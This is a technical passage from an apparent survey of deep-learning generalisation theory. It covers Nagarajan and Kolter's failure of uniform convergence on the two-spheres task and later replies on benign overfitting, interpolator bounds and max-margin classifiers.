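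Nagarajan and Kolter also argue informally that the class of classifiers from the linear example is not learnable in the strict sense. They draw n points from the original distribution, flip their labels, and define a harder distribution that produces an ordinary example half the time and one of the flipped points the other half.

The class contains a classifier that does almost perfectly on this distribution, namely the one the algorithm returns after training on the noise-negated version of the n points. On each of the n points themselves, its output times the original label is about −28, so it predicts the flipped label. It still classifies ordinary examples correctly.

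A learning rule that sees only n examples from the harder distribution will very probably miss at least a quarter of the flipped points. It can't tell an unseen flipped point from an ordinary example, so Nagarajan and Kolter estimate that any rule will get about half of the missed points wrong, which gives an error of at least 1/16 on the harder distribution, however large n is. On the original distribution, one gradient step per example is enough to get almost everything right.

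## The same failure in a network trained by SGD, and the limits of the result

Nagarajan and Kolter could prove their results for the linear classifier and the exponential network because a formula gives the outcome of training in both cases. No such formula exists for a finite ReLU network trained by SGD, so they ran an experiment on a task that makes a bad dataset easy to construct.

### Two spheres

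Each input has 1,000 coordinates. The two classes are distributed uniformly over concentric spheres, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.1. No coordinate is pure noise, and there are fewer input dimensions than training examples, so the task lacks two of the more artificial features of the linear example.

The network has one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLU units and about 100 million weights. Nagarajan and Kolter trained it on sets of 4,096 to 65,536 points, using SGD on the cross-entropy loss with a batch size of 64, and stopped once 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell roughly as n^(−0.5), where n is the training set size, so sixteen times as much data cut it to about a quarter.

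To make the bad dataset, they moved every training point straight outwards or inwards to the other sphere and changed its label to match. If the two classes are equally likely, the moved points have the same distribution as a fresh training set. The trained network misclassified all of them, even with more than 60,000 points, although the training procedure was not designed to cause this. By the same argument as in the linear example, every two-sided uniform convergence bound for this network is nearly vacuous.

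Locus Lab repeated the experiment on a smaller scale, with 500 dimensions, radii of 1 and 1.2, 10,000 hidden units and up to 8,192 examples. The error on the moved points stayed at or very near 100% while the test error fell.

Gilmer and colleagues had already used the two spheres in 2018 to study adversarial examples. They found that a small perturbation can make the network misclassify a random test point. As Nagarajan explains, this does not prove that uniform convergence fails, because a uniform convergence bound may exclude atypical datasets, and a set of points found by searching for mistakes may be atypical. A proof needs a misclassified set that is built from the training set but has the same distribution as a real dataset.

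The network can be right about nearly all new points and wrong about every moved one because the moved points are so close to the training data. Each is only 0.1 away from its original, whereas a new point is typically about 1.3 away from even the nearest of the 65,536 training points, because two random directions in 1,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Mistakes made only near the training points therefore hardly affect the test error.

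### The shape of the boundary

Nagarajan and Kolter drew the decision boundary in flat slices through the centre of the spheres. In a slice containing two training points, the boundary bulges out past the outer sphere near each training point on the inner sphere, and dips inside the inner sphere near each one on the outer sphere. In a slice through two test points, the boundary is irregular but very probably runs between the spheres.

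They conjecture that SGD behaves similarly in overparameterised deep networks generally. The network would generalise because its boundary is simple on a large scale, but the boundary would also have many small fluctuations whose positions depend on the training set, and these would prevent uniform convergence from explaining the generalisation.

They use the fact that, under some conditions, a very wide network behaves like a linear model w·φ(x), where φ(x) is a long list of random features of the input. They conjecture that the learned weights split into two parts, w = w₁ + w₂. The part w₁ determines the output on most new inputs and gives a simple boundary, so a uniform convergence bound for w₁·φ(x) alone might be small. The part w₂ consists of meaningless signals that gradient descent picked up from the training set. It contributes almost nothing on most new inputs but distorts the boundary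 in rare regions.

The linear example has exactly this form, with the signal weights as w₁ and the noise weights as w₂. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that bounds for compressed, noisy or further optimised networks may be small because these modifications suppress w₂.

### Why the network gets the moved points wrong

The 2019 experiment showed that the network misclassifies the moved points, but not why. In *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021) proved that the same failure occurs in infinitely wide ReLU networks trained to convergence on the squared error. The only bias term in their networks is a constant b, learned in training and added to the output.

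Without b, the task would be impossible. Doubling the input of a ReLU network without bias terms doubles its output, so the sign of the output depends only on the input's direction. A training point and its moved copy lie in the same direction, so the network would give them the same label, and the test error would be 50%. With b, the output along any ray from the centre is a straight line that starts at b. Training on the squared error makes this line pass through +1 at an inner training point, or −1 at an outer one.

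This determines where the line crosses zero, which is the boundary. The boundary is at distance b/(b − 1) from the centre in the direction of an inner training point, and at 1.1b/(b + 1) in the direction of an outer one. The moved copies are classified correctly only if both distances lie between 1 and 1.1.

| Output bias b | Boundary towards an inner training point | Boundary towards an outer training point | Moved points the network gets right |
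|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.92 | None |
| 10.5 | 1.105 | 1.004 | Those moved inwards |
| 15 | 1.07 | 1.03 | All |
| 21 | 1.05 | 1.05 | All |

The first row reproduces Nagarajan and Kolter's pictures, in which the boundary bulges past the outer sphere and dips inside the inner one. In a direction far from any training point, the boundary can still fall between the spheres, so the network can generalise.

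Bachmann and colleagues proved that the accuracy on the moved points can take only the three values in the table, and that it switches between them at b = 10 and b = 11 for these radii. They also showed that, in an averaged version of the model, b rises towards 21 as the training set grows, so the effect disappears with enough data. Giving the output bias a larger random starting value has the same result without extra data, but only up to a limit that depends on the training set.

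Their experiments, on 100-dimensional spheres of radius 1 and 1.11, showed sharp jumps at the predicted sample sizes. A larger starting bias also removed the effect and improved test accuracy in an ordinary network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, which their theory does not cover.

They then tried to split the network into a clean and a noisy part, as the conjecture suggests. Their model's prediction is a sum of components, as many as there are training examples, which they compute from the matrix of similarities between training points. Keeping only the component that best matched the labels gave perfect training and test accuracy. But for small training sets this component still misclassified the moved points, and its accuracy on them improved only slowly with n. Other combinations of components did no better.

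This counts against the most natural way of finding w₁. It is weaker evidence against the conjecture itself, because the conjecture requires a w₁ that hardly depends on the choice of training set, while each component is a function of the training points and may retain information about their positions.

Bachmann and colleagues conclude that the failure comes from combining this dataset with a network that relies more on direction than on distance from the centre, and that it does not carry over directly to other data. The first conclusion is well supported for the spheres, but the second is an inference because they tested no other data. Their remedy also does not fix the linear example, where the problem comes from noise weights rather than a bias term.

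### Where the failure stops

Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that the failure requires the spheres to be close together. When the outer sphere has radius 2, SGD learns to separate the classes perfectly, with zero error on both the test data and the moved points. A calculation by Bachmann and colleagues supports this, although it assumes a different loss. With radii of 1 and 2, the output bias only has to exceed 2, compared with 11 before. Locus Lab adds that stopping training early may also make the network classify the moved points correctly.

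The failure also weakens when the training set is large relative to the network. The network gets every moved point wrong only if it is wide enough or the input has enough dimensions. For any fixed configuration, Locus Lab expects a large enough training set to make the error on the moved points small, but points out that uniform convergence still fails at every smaller training set size.

Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, give a good reason to take the smaller sample sizes seriously. The puzzle concerns a particular network at a particular sample size, so a result about very large n may explain little. They observe that there are only finitely many ResNet-50 networks with 32-bit weights, so even the finite-class bound eventually becomes informative. But ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million weights, so that bound would drop below 1 only at around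 284 million images, and ImageNet has 1.28 million.

Nagarajan and Kolter give what they call a very informal answer to the objection about distant spheres. Their quantity T, the tightest algorithm-dependent uniform convergence bound, assumes exact knowledge of the data distribution. The bounds people compute in practice assume little more than a limit on the length of the input vectors, so they have to hold for many distributions at once.

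Suppose the spheres have radii 1 and 2, and the learned boundary lies at about 1.5 in most directions but bulges to 1.55 or dips to 1.45 near training points. These fluctuations are too small to reach either sphere. On a different distribution, with spheres of radii 1.47 and 1.53, the same classifier would do well on most points but get every suitably moved training point wrong. A bound that also covers this second distribution would have to be nearly vacuous.

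The argument works only if the bulges near training points are larger than the irregularities of the boundary elsewhere. This held in the experiment with radii 1 and 1.1, but Nagarajan and Kolter give no measurements for distant spheres. The conclusion is also weaker than their theorem, because it applies only to bounds that use little information about the data, while the theorem covers every two-sided bound.

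### Other conditions on the result

At a fixed input dimension, the test error falls as the number of training examples n grows in the sphere experiment but rises in the linear example. Spreading the signal around each class centre makes the error in the linear example fall with n too, but only while the number of noise coordinates D stays far larger than n. With K = 10 signal coordinates and D = 20 million, the error would be roughly 0.10 at 1,000 examples and 0.03 at 10,000, but would rise to about 0.05 at 100,000, where noise dominates the error.

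None of the examples uses explicit regularisation, and Nagarajan and Kolter say that uniform convergence may still work with weight decay. They set this case aside because the puzzle is mainly about networks that generalise without explicit regularisation. Weight decay could plausibly matter because the noise weights in the linear example come from single training points, and Chatterjee and Zielinski describe decay as a constant pull towards zero that only directions supported by many points can overcome. But if each gradient step in the linear example used the whole training set, every step would add the same vector to the weights, so decay would only rescale them and the classifier would make the same mistakes. Experiments would be needed to find out whether decay helps on the spheres.

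The result for the spheres also applies only to two-sided bounds, because the network again does worse on the bad dataset than on new data.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The evidence is strongest for the claim that existing bounds are loose. In trained networks, the bounds were vacuous, ranked networks badly and, in some settings, grew with the training set. Locus Lab reports that the growth continued when they enlarged MNIST up to sixteenfold with additional digits. They also argue that a few unusually difficult digits do not cause the growth, because the bounds also grew on the spheres, where all points on the same sphere are equally hard.

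A bound can rise even when T is small, so the failure of uniform convergence itself is a separate claim. Nagarajan and Kolter proved it for the linear classifier and the exponential network. For the ReLU network on spheres, the evidence is their measurements and the later proof for infinite width. These results show that there are distributions on which an algorithm generalises but no two-sided bound explains why, and the distributions were chosen to make this happen.

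The claim that uniform convergence fails for practical deep networks is still a conjecture. The title of the 2019 paper says only that uniform convergence "may be unable" to explain generalisation, and the abstract casts doubt on its power. Later descriptions go further. Locus Lab writes that the search for smaller classes would be "futile in deep learning", and Chatterjee and Zielinski take the paper as a strong argument against any method based on uniform convergence. The evidence for the conjecture is indirect. The bounds on MNIST grow, as one would expect if it were true, but they would also grow if norms were a poor description of the networks that SGD finds.

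Direct evidence of this failure on a task such as MNIST would be a bad dataset for that task. Nagarajan and Kolter built their bad datasets using symmetries of the spheres and the Gaussian noise that turn one typical training set into another. Handwritten digits have no obvious symmetry of this kind.

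## Replies that keep uniform convergence but apply it to something else

Nagarajan and Kolter ruled out one use of uniform convergence, in which a class fixed before training contains the learned classifier and every member has similar training and test errors. Researchers can still apply the technique to a different classifier that behaves much like the learned one, or only to the members of the class that fit the training set. They had tried both by mid-2020, mostly in linear models.

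### A surrogate that forgets some of the data

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, compare the learned classifier f with a surrogate g, which may be random. Averaged over training sets,

gap of f = (test error of f − test error of g) + (gap of g) + (training error of g − training error of f).

This holds for any surrogate g because the errors of g cancel. Uniform convergence is then needed only to bound the generalization gap of g. If f has zero training error, a surrogate that ignores some details of the training set may make a few training mistakes but come from a much simpler class.

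Negrea and colleagues needed a new definition of when such a class is simple enough, because classical uniform convergence concerns one problem with a growing number of examples, whereas in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example the input dimension has to grow with that number. They consider a sequence of problems, each with its own inputs, distribution, class and number of examples. The classes have the structural Glivenko–Cantelli property if the largest difference between test and training error within the class, averaged over training sets, goes to zero along the sequence. The difference is two-sided, as in Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem.

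Their first example resembles Nagarajan's artificial learner, but its inputs are strings of 2d random bits, labelled by whether at most half of the bits are ones. The learner is wrong only on the strings made by flipping every bit of a training input, which are at most n of the 2^(2d) possible strings. These flipped strings form the bad dataset.

The surrogate discards the first k bits of each training input. To classify a new string, it redraws those bits at random and applies the learner to the altered training set. The original bits were just as random, so the average test error doesn't change, and the first difference in the decomposition is zero. The surrogate misclassifies the opposite of a training input only when the redrawn bits match the discarded ones, so its error on the bad dataset drops from 1 to about 2^(−k). With 1,000 examples of 100 bits each, discarding 20 bits gives a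 bound of 0.014 on the gap, while discarding 10 gives a vacuous bound.

This example illustrates the method but doesn't need it, because there are at most n wrong strings, which already bounds the test error. Negrea and colleagues also warn that a surrogate can make the argument circular. If the surrogate doesn't depend on the training set, uniform convergence holds trivially and the decomposition only restates the gap of f. The original problem also remains if the surrogate keeps all the information in f, because it is then f itself.

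They accept the impossibility theorem, because f still belongs to no class with a small two-sided bound. Nagarajan and Kolter had considered a similar approach, deleting the noise weights from their linear classifier, but objected that a guarantee for the modified classifier does not explain the original. The decomposition partly answers this objection by accounting for the difference between the two classifiers. But a separate argument must bound that difference, so uniform convergence explains only part of the result.

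### Benign overfitting

The second example of Negrea and colleagues, like most of the later replies, concerns linear regression with noisy labels. The label of an input x is w*·x plus random noise of variance σ², where w* is a fixed weight vector. The test error here is the average squared difference between prediction and label, and no predictor can bring it below σ². When inputs have more coordinates than there are training examples, many weight vectors fit the noisy labels exactly. Gradient descent started at zero finds the shortest of them, the minimum-norm interpolator.

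Overfitting is benign when such a predictor fits all the noise and its test error still approaches σ² as n grows. Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler (2020), in *Benign overfitting in linear regression*, gave nearly matching necessary and sufficient conditions for this to happen with the minimum-norm interpolator. The conditions depend on how the variance of the inputs is spread over directions.

*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) uses a simple case that resembles Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example. Each input has K signal coordinates with variance 1 and D junk coordinates that don't affect the label and have variance λ/D. K is fixed, D is far larger than n, and λ grows more slowly than n.

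The junk parts of the training inputs each have squared length about λ and are nearly perpendicular to each other. To remove an error of r on one example, the predictor can add r/λ times that example's junk to its weights. This adds r²/λ to their squared length and changes no other training prediction. The minimum-norm interpolator therefore minimises

(squared length of the signal weights) + (1/λ) × (sum of the squared errors that the signal weights leave on the training set).

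This is ridge regression, or least squares with a penalty on the length of the weights. When λ is much smaller than n, the penalty has little effect and the signal weights come close to w*. The junk weights fit the label noise, but the junk in a new input is nearly perpendicular to all of the training junk, so the fitted noise barely affects new predictions.

For regression of this kind, Negrea and colleagues' surrogate is the minimum-norm interpolator of the same inputs with the label noise removed. Its training error, measured against the noisy labels, is about σ² instead of zero. Its generalisation gap goes to zero uniformly over all the surrogates that could arise. The remaining term is the effect of the label noise on the test error, which they bound using a result from the 2020 paper by Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler.

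They originally claimed that the surrogates had the structural Glivenko–Cantelli property under slightly weaker conditions than the 2020 paper assumed, and they used this to derive a new bound on the test error. Alexander Tsigler then pointed out an error, which they traced to a missing hypothesis in a technical lemma. The corrected version assumes the same conditions as the 2020 paper, and its bound essentially matches the known one. For linear regression, the surrogate therefore reinterprets an existing guarantee.

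### Counting only predictors that fit the training set

An interpolating predictor has zero training error, so the gap equals the test error, and a bound that shows benign overfitting must converge to exactly σ². Suppose σ² = 0.5 and w* has squared length 0.5, all in the signal coordinates. Always predicting zero then gives a test error of 1, so a bound that is too large by a factor of two guarantees nothing better than ignoring the inputs. Mikhail Belkin, a leading researcher on interpolation, said in a 2019 talk that there were no uniform bounds with tight enough constants "and no reason they should exist".

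Zhou and colleagues first show that ordinary uniform convergence fails in the junk example. The minimum-norm interpolator has squared length of about σ²n/λ, so any ball that contains it must be large. The gap of a weight vector in the ball depends on the distance between the sample covariance and the true covariance, which shrinks only as √(λ/n). Some weight vectors in the ball therefore have a gap of order σ²√(n/λ), which grows without limit. For n = 10,000 and λ = 100, this is around 10σ², ignoring constants.

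Nagarajan and Kolter's argument shows that no other fixed class works either. Reversing the sign of every junk coordinate in the training set while keeping the labels gives an equally likely training set. In the simplest case, with no signal coordinates, the labels are pure noise, and a predictor trained on the reversed set outputs −y on an original input with label y. Its squared error on that input is (2y)², which averages 4σ², while its test error is about σ². Every two-sided bound must therefore be at least 3σ². Zhou and colleagues prove the same limit when there are signal coordinates, and for many interpolating algorithms, including the one that minimises the sum of absolute weights.

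They then consider only weight vectors of length at most A that have zero error on the original training set. This excludes the predictor trained on the reversed set, whose error on the original set is 4σ². If A is α times the length of the minimum-norm interpolator, the largest test error among the remaining predictors tends to α²σ². An interpolator 10% longer than the minimum-norm one therefore has a test error of at most 1.21σ² in the limit.

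The α² comes from the limit on an interpolator's squared length. Every other interpolator is the minimum-norm one plus a vector u that changes no training prediction. The two are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add, which leaves u a squared length of at most (α² − 1)σ²n/λ. If u changes one signal weight by 1, the test error rises by 1, but cancelling the effect on n training examples takes junk weights with a squared length of about n/λ. Each unit of squared length can therefore raise the test error by only about λ/n, so u can raise it by at most (α² − 1)σ².

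Both restrictions are necessary, since without the limit on length u could add unlimited error. The class now depends on the sample, which makes this a weaker notion of uniform convergence than Nagarajan and Kolter's. Zhou and colleagues point out that it has a long history in the theory of learning without noise, going back to Vapnik and to Leslie Valiant. The quantity that Nagarajan and Kolter defined remains at least 3σ² in this example, and the new bound succeeds because it applies to a different quantity.

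The same restriction would not give a useful bound for Nagarajan and Kolter's own linear classifier. In the worked example with 1,000 training points, reversing the sign of f_S's signal weights and leaving its noise weights alone does not change the length of the weight vector. On training points, the output times the label falls from about 36 to about 28, so the classifier still gets all of them right. On new points it falls from about 4 to about −4, so the classifier gets nearly all of them wrong. A class of classifiers with zero training error and weight vectors of limited length therefore includes one with a test error near 1. In *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails*, Glasgow, Wei and colleagues (2022) proved that, for this kind of problem, even one-sided uniform convergence fails if the bound has to hold whatever the direction of the signal, although classifiers with nearly the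 largest possible margin still generalise.

### Gaussian width and exact constants

Zhou and colleagues suspected that a similar bound holds far beyond the junk example. For inputs of typical length B, they expected every interpolator of length at most A to have a test error of at most about A²B²/n, which is the square of the AB/√n bound on the Rademacher complexity of linear classifiers. Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari had proved a bound of almost this form in 2010, but with an extra factor of 200,000 ln³ n.

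Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, proved it for Gaussian inputs with a factor that tends to 1. Their general theorem uses the Gaussian width of a set of vectors. To find it, draw a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, take its largest absolute inner product with any member of the set, and average over draws. It is close to Rademacher complexity, with Gaussian numbers in place of random signs. After rescaling the weight vectors by the covariance of the inputs, every interpolator in the class satisfies, with high probability and for large n,

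test error ≤ about (Gaussian width)² / n.

For weight vectors of length at most A, the width is at most AB, so the bound is A²B²/n. In the junk example, A² is about σ²n/λ and B² is λ + K, so the bound is about σ²(1 + K/λ), which tends to σ² as λ grows.

The proof uses the Gaussian minmax theorem to replace the random matrix of training inputs with two random vectors. In the simplified problem, a weight vector w can fit the training set only if n times its test error is at most about (H·w)², where H is a Gaussian vector with the same covariance as the inputs. Dividing by n and taking the largest value over the class gives the bound.

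To turn this into a guarantee for the minimum-norm interpolator, Koehler and colleagues also bound its length. They separate a few directions in which the inputs vary a lot from all the rest, whose total variance is V. Leaving out corrections that vanish as n grows,

test error ≤ (σ + ‖w*‖ √(V/n))².

In the junk example, V is λ. With σ² and ‖w*‖² both 0.5, n = 10,000 and λ = 100, the limiting formula gives a bound of 0.605, between the best possible error of 0.5 and the error of 1 from always predicting zero. However, the limiting formula omits correction terms, in which the proof allows a constant as large as 66. With that constant, the theorem applies only when there are more than 10,000 examples.

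Overfitting is then benign under three conditions. The directions with large variance must be few compared with n, ‖w*‖²V must be small compared with n, and the effective number of remaining directions must be much larger than n. This effective number equals the actual number when the remaining directions have equal variances. For the junk example, the conditions mean that K/n, λ/n and n/D all go to zero. The three conditions are slightly more general than those of the 2020 paper.

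Unlike the surrogate argument, this one explains good generalisation by the small norm of the weights. It also applies to every interpolator with small norm, which matters in practice because training rarely finds the exact minimum-norm solution. It is a counterexample to the view that no form of uniform convergence can account for predictors that fit noise, but it covers only linear regression with Gaussian inputs and relies on the same change of definition as Zhou and colleagues' result.

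### What the trained predictor alone cannot reveal

Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about the same predictor. Their result covers any bound on the excess error (the test error minus the smallest possible error) that depends only on the learned predictor, n and δ, whether or not it comes from uniform convergence. The bound must hold for a broad family of distributions and must not get much worse when n increases slightly. For every such bound, there are Gaussian distributions on which the minimum-norm interpolator has an excess error of order 1/√n, but for most values of n the bound exceeds a fixed constant at least half of the time.

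The proof sets up two situations that give the same predictors. In the bad situation, the distribution draws every input from a finite list only a constant factor longer than the training set. Many of these inputs appear exactly once in training, and the predictor reproduces their single noisy label. A fresh label for the same input has independent noise, so the expected error on these inputs is 2σ² instead of σ², and the excess error stays above a constant.

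Some inputs on the list appear several times, with different labels. The minimum-norm rule fits the average of those labels, so it returns the same predictor when the copies of each input are merged into one with the average label. The merged training set is indistinguishable from an ordinary sample from a distribution whose inputs never repeat, where overfitting is benign. A bound that depends only on the predictor and the number of examples cannot distinguish the two cases, so it must be large in both.

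Bartlett and Long's theorem concerns guarantees of good accuracy, so unlike Nagarajan and Kolter's, it is not limited to two-sided bounds. It also covers more kinds of proof, but only for linear regression.

This result does not contradict Koehler and colleagues, who explain that their bound also uses the fact that the training error is zero. In the bad case the repeated inputs have conflicting labels, so no predictor can fit them all, and a bound that uses the training error can distinguish this case. They also bound the test error itself, and converting this into a bound on the excess error requires knowing the noise level σ². Together, the two results show that short weights are not enough to certify near-optimal predictions, which also requires the training error, the noise level and some knowledge of how the inputs are distributed.

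### An exact comparison in random-feature models

The junk example has parameters with no obvious counterpart in a neural network. In *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models*, Yang, Bai and Mei (2021) study a model that is closer to a neural network. It is a two-layer network whose hidden weights stay at their random initial values, so training changes only the output weights. They let the input dimension, the number of hidden units and n grow in proportion, and derive exact limits for the test error and the uniform bounds.

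Yang and colleagues compare the test error of the minimum-norm interpolator with two bounds over a ball of output weights whose squared radius is 1.5 times the interpolator's squared norm. One is the ordinary uniform convergence bound, and the other covers only the interpolators in the ball. The table gives the rates for very wide networks, which they read off numerically from their formulas. With label noise, the last three rows show the excess over σ².

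| Quantity | No label noise | Ten times the data | With label noise | Ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared norm of the interpolator | Constant | × 1 | n | × 10 |
| Ordinary uniform bound | n^(−1/2) | × 0.32 | n^(1/2) | × 3.2 |
| Uniform bound over interpolators | n^(−1) | × 0.1 | Constant | × 1 |
| Test error | n^(−2) | × 0.01 | n^(−1) | × 0.1 |

With label noise, the ordinary bound grows because fitting the noise takes a squared norm proportional to n. Norms also grew in the MNIST experiment, but without added noise. In this model they stay constant when the labels are clean, so the model does not reproduce whatever caused the growth on MNIST.

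Restricting the bound to interpolators makes it finite, but its excess over σ² does not shrink, so it cannot show that the overfitting is benign. Koehler and colleagues reply that this excess is expected when the ball is too large by a constant factor. In the junk example, a ball with 1.5 times the minimum squared norm gives a bound of 1.5σ². They suggest that the excess might vanish as the ball shrinks towards the minimum norm.

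That reply is fair, but when the ball is as small as possible, the only interpolator it contains is the minimum-norm one, and the bound is that predictor's test error. The bound is therefore informative only if a separate argument limits the norm accurately. Koehler and colleagues have such an argument for Gaussian regression, but Yang and colleagues do not offer one for random features. Without label noise, the bound over interpolators goes to zero, but more slowly than the test error, so it still fails Nagarajan and Kolter's requirement that the two fall together.

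Both bounds do predict the effect of width correctly. As the number of hidden units N grows, they and the test error all approach their limits at a rate of 1/N. The theorem assumes a linear target function and two technical properties of random matrices that Yang and colleagues expect to be true but did not prove. The model is also still linear in its trained weights.

### Beyond Gaussian data and linear models

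Later work first relaxed the requirement of zero training error. *Optimistic Rates* (Zhou, Koehler and colleagues, 2021) proves a bound for Gaussian regression at any level of training error, so it also covers ridge regression and predictors that nearly interpolate. *Uniform Convergence with Square-Root Lipschitz Loss* (2023) generalises the bound to losses whose square root has a bounded rate of change, such as squared error. Up to a factor close to 1, the square root of the test loss is at most the square root of the training loss plus a complexity term of order 1/√n. When the training loss is zero, only the complexity term remains, as in the bound for interpolators.

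*A Non-Asymptotic Moreau Envelope Theory for High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2022) extends the method to any loss function and to models that apply a further function to a linear prediction. The proof still requires Gaussian inputs, and the minmax theorem does not apply to two-layer networks or multi-class problems, because their outputs are vectors.

The Gaussian assumption matters. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, study interpolators that minimise other norms, partly because optimisers such as Adam can favour them. They assume independent coordinates without heavy tails and measure weights by the ℓ_p norm. For every p above 1, they prove that overfitting is benign under conditions similar to the earlier ones, and for p of at least 2 the conditions match those of Koehler and colleagues. Their proof does not use uniform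 convergence. They show that the size of the weights needed to fit errors with junk coordinates depends almost only on the Euclidean length of the list of errors, so the predictor behaves like least squares on the signal.

For p = 1 the result can fail. Koehler and colleagues had proved benign overfitting for the ℓ₁ norm with Gaussian inputs when the number of coordinates is more than exponential in n. Barzilai and Shamir replace the Gaussian coordinates with random signs of the same variance. They show that the excess error is then at least σ² ln n/9 with probability at least 1/5. Their theorem needs about 42 million coordinates for 20 examples. With so many coordinates, every pattern of signs across the training examples occurs in some coordinate. The ℓ₁ norm needed to fit the errors then depends only on the largest error, so a single extreme noise value can pull the signal weights away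 from w*.

Koehler and colleagues name deep networks as an open challenge for their method. Proofs of benign overfitting in networks exist for simple cases. Glasgow and colleagues cite two such proofs, both from 2022, by Frei and colleagues for two-layer networks and by Cao and colleagues for a simplified convolutional network. They note that both assume an input dimension of at least n².

*Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) uses stability to study deep ReLU networks that interpolate with the smallest norm. Stability limits how much the predictor can change when one training example changes. But benign overfitting is also hard to explain using stability. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) explains that an interpolator has to match the noise in every label, so replacing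 one example can change it noticeably. The test error stays low because most of the change lies in directions that hardly matter for new inputs.

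## Margin and stability guarantees that do without uniform convergence

Proofs that use surrogates or bounds over interpolating predictors still rely partly on uniform convergence, but Glasgow and colleagues do without it. They study two problems in which uniform convergence provably fails, and show that a classifier generalises there if its normalised margin is close to the largest that any classifier of the same kind can reach on the training set. The normalised margin is the smallest margin on any training example after the weights are scaled to a fixed length.

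### Signal and junk in a linear classifier

The first problem adapts Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example. Each input is a signal yμ plus a junk vector perpendicular to μ, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and μ is a fixed vector of length 1. The junk points in a random direction and, in d dimensions, has length about σ√d. The outcome depends mainly on

κ = n/(dσ²),

which is n times the squared length of the signal divided by the squared length of the junk. In Nagarajan and Kolter's own example, κ is 1/8.

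A unit weight vector can fit the training set in two ways. If it points along μ, every training example has margin 1. If it points along the sum of the training junk vectors, each multiplied by its label, it memorises the examples without using μ, and each has a margin of about 1/√κ.

A mixture has a larger margin than either alone. With signal weight α and junk weight β, where α² + β² = 1, the margin is α + β/√κ, which reaches its maximum of √(1 + 1/κ) when α/β = √κ. On a new point the signal still contributes α, but the memorised junk adds only noise, as in Nagarajan and Kolter's example, with a standard deviation of about βσ.

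The table works this out for 1,000 examples in 400,000 dimensions with σ = 0.1, so that κ = 0.25.

| Weights | Training margin | Share of the largest margin | Output × label on a new point | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal only | 1 | 45% | 1 | 0 |
| Junk only | 2 | 89% | 0 ± 0.1 | 50% |
| Best mixture | 2.24 | 100% | 0.45 ± 0.09 | Below 10⁻⁶ |
| Best mixture with the signal reversed | 1.34 | 60% | −0.45 ± 0.09 | Almost 100% |

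Margin size alone is a poor guide to generalisation here. The classifier with the smallest margin in the table makes no errors, while one with 60% of the largest margin gets almost everything wrong. But any classifier whose margin is close enough to the largest must generalise.

The proof splits the weights into a signal part and a junk part. Junk alone can reach a margin of only about 1/√κ, while the largest margin is at least about √(1 + 1/κ). In the example these margins are 2 and 2.24, so any classifier with more than 89% of the largest margin must give the signal a positive weight. The closer its margin is to the largest, the larger that weight must be. By the same calculation, a classifier with 95% of the largest margin can have a test error of 7%, while one with 99% has an error below 0.05%.

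The theorem states this for any κ above zero, provided that d is at least some constant times n. With probability at least 1 − 3e^(−n), every classifier whose margin is within a small fraction of the largest has test error at most

e^(−κ/(36σ²)) + e^(−n/8).

The constant and the permitted fraction depend on κ. The estimate is loose, giving about 0.5 for the example in the table. If σ is 0.02 and d is 10 million, κ is unchanged and the formula gives about 3 × 10⁻⁸.

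### Why ordinary margin bounds miss the jump

An ordinary margin bound has the form G/γ^p, where γ is the normalised margin and G does not depend on the classifier. In the linear margin bound, p is 1. Glasgow and colleagues prove that if κ is below 1, no bound of this form that holds for every direction of μ can show that the classifier with the largest margin has a small test error.

Let S be a training set with signal direction μ. Reversing the signal in every example, while keeping the junk and the labels, gives a typical training set S′ for the problem with signal direction −μ. A learner that finds nearly the largest margin on S′ returns the classifier in the last row of the table. Because the bound has to cover both problems, it has to cover this classifier too. The classifier gets every example in S right, with 60% of the largest margin, but almost every new point wrong.

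So the bound must be about 1 at 60% of the largest margin, and at the largest margin it can be no smaller than 0.6^p. That is 0.6 for p = 1 and 0.36 for p = 2, while the true error is less than one in a million. More data of the same kind would not help if κ stayed the same. The 60% is the failing classifier's margin as a fraction of the largest, which equals (1 − κ)/(1 + κ). This fraction is exactly half when κ is 1/3 and approaches 1 as κ falls, so for small κ the bound is vacuous for any fixed p.

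The same pair of training sets rules out one-sided uniform convergence, because the reversed classifier has zero training error on S and a test error near 1. Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem did not rule out one-sided bounds because it concerns a single distribution, for which one can restrict the class to classifiers whose signal has the correct sign. Glasgow and colleagues require the class to contain the learner's output, with probability at least 3/4, for every distribution in a family, and two distributions with opposite signals are enough. With only one distribution, their method rules out only two-sided uniform convergence.

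They defend the extra assumption by arguing that someone designing a bound rarely knows the true distribution, but may know the type of problem it comes from. This seems fair, since the 2017 theorem and its successors hold for every distribution and so meet the assumption. A bound that used some knowledge of the signal's direction could still fall outside the assumption.

The argument also requires κ < 1. The reversed classifier fits S only if its junk part outweighs its signal part, and in the best mixture the signal contributes κ times as much to the training margin as the junk does. If κ > 1, the reversed classifier misclassifies the training examples and the counterexample fails.

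### A two-layer network on an XOR task

In the second problem the signal is one of four points, μ₁, −μ₁, μ₂ and −μ₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ are perpendicular unit vectors. The first two points have label +1 and the others −1. No linear classifier can separate the two labels, because each occupies two opposite corners of a square, as in XOR. Each input also has junk in the remaining dimensions.

The classifier is a network with one hidden layer, whose units output max(0, z)^h for some power h between 1 and 2. Training changes only the hidden weights, and the output weights stay at +1 or −1. With h = 1 the units would be ordinary ReLUs.

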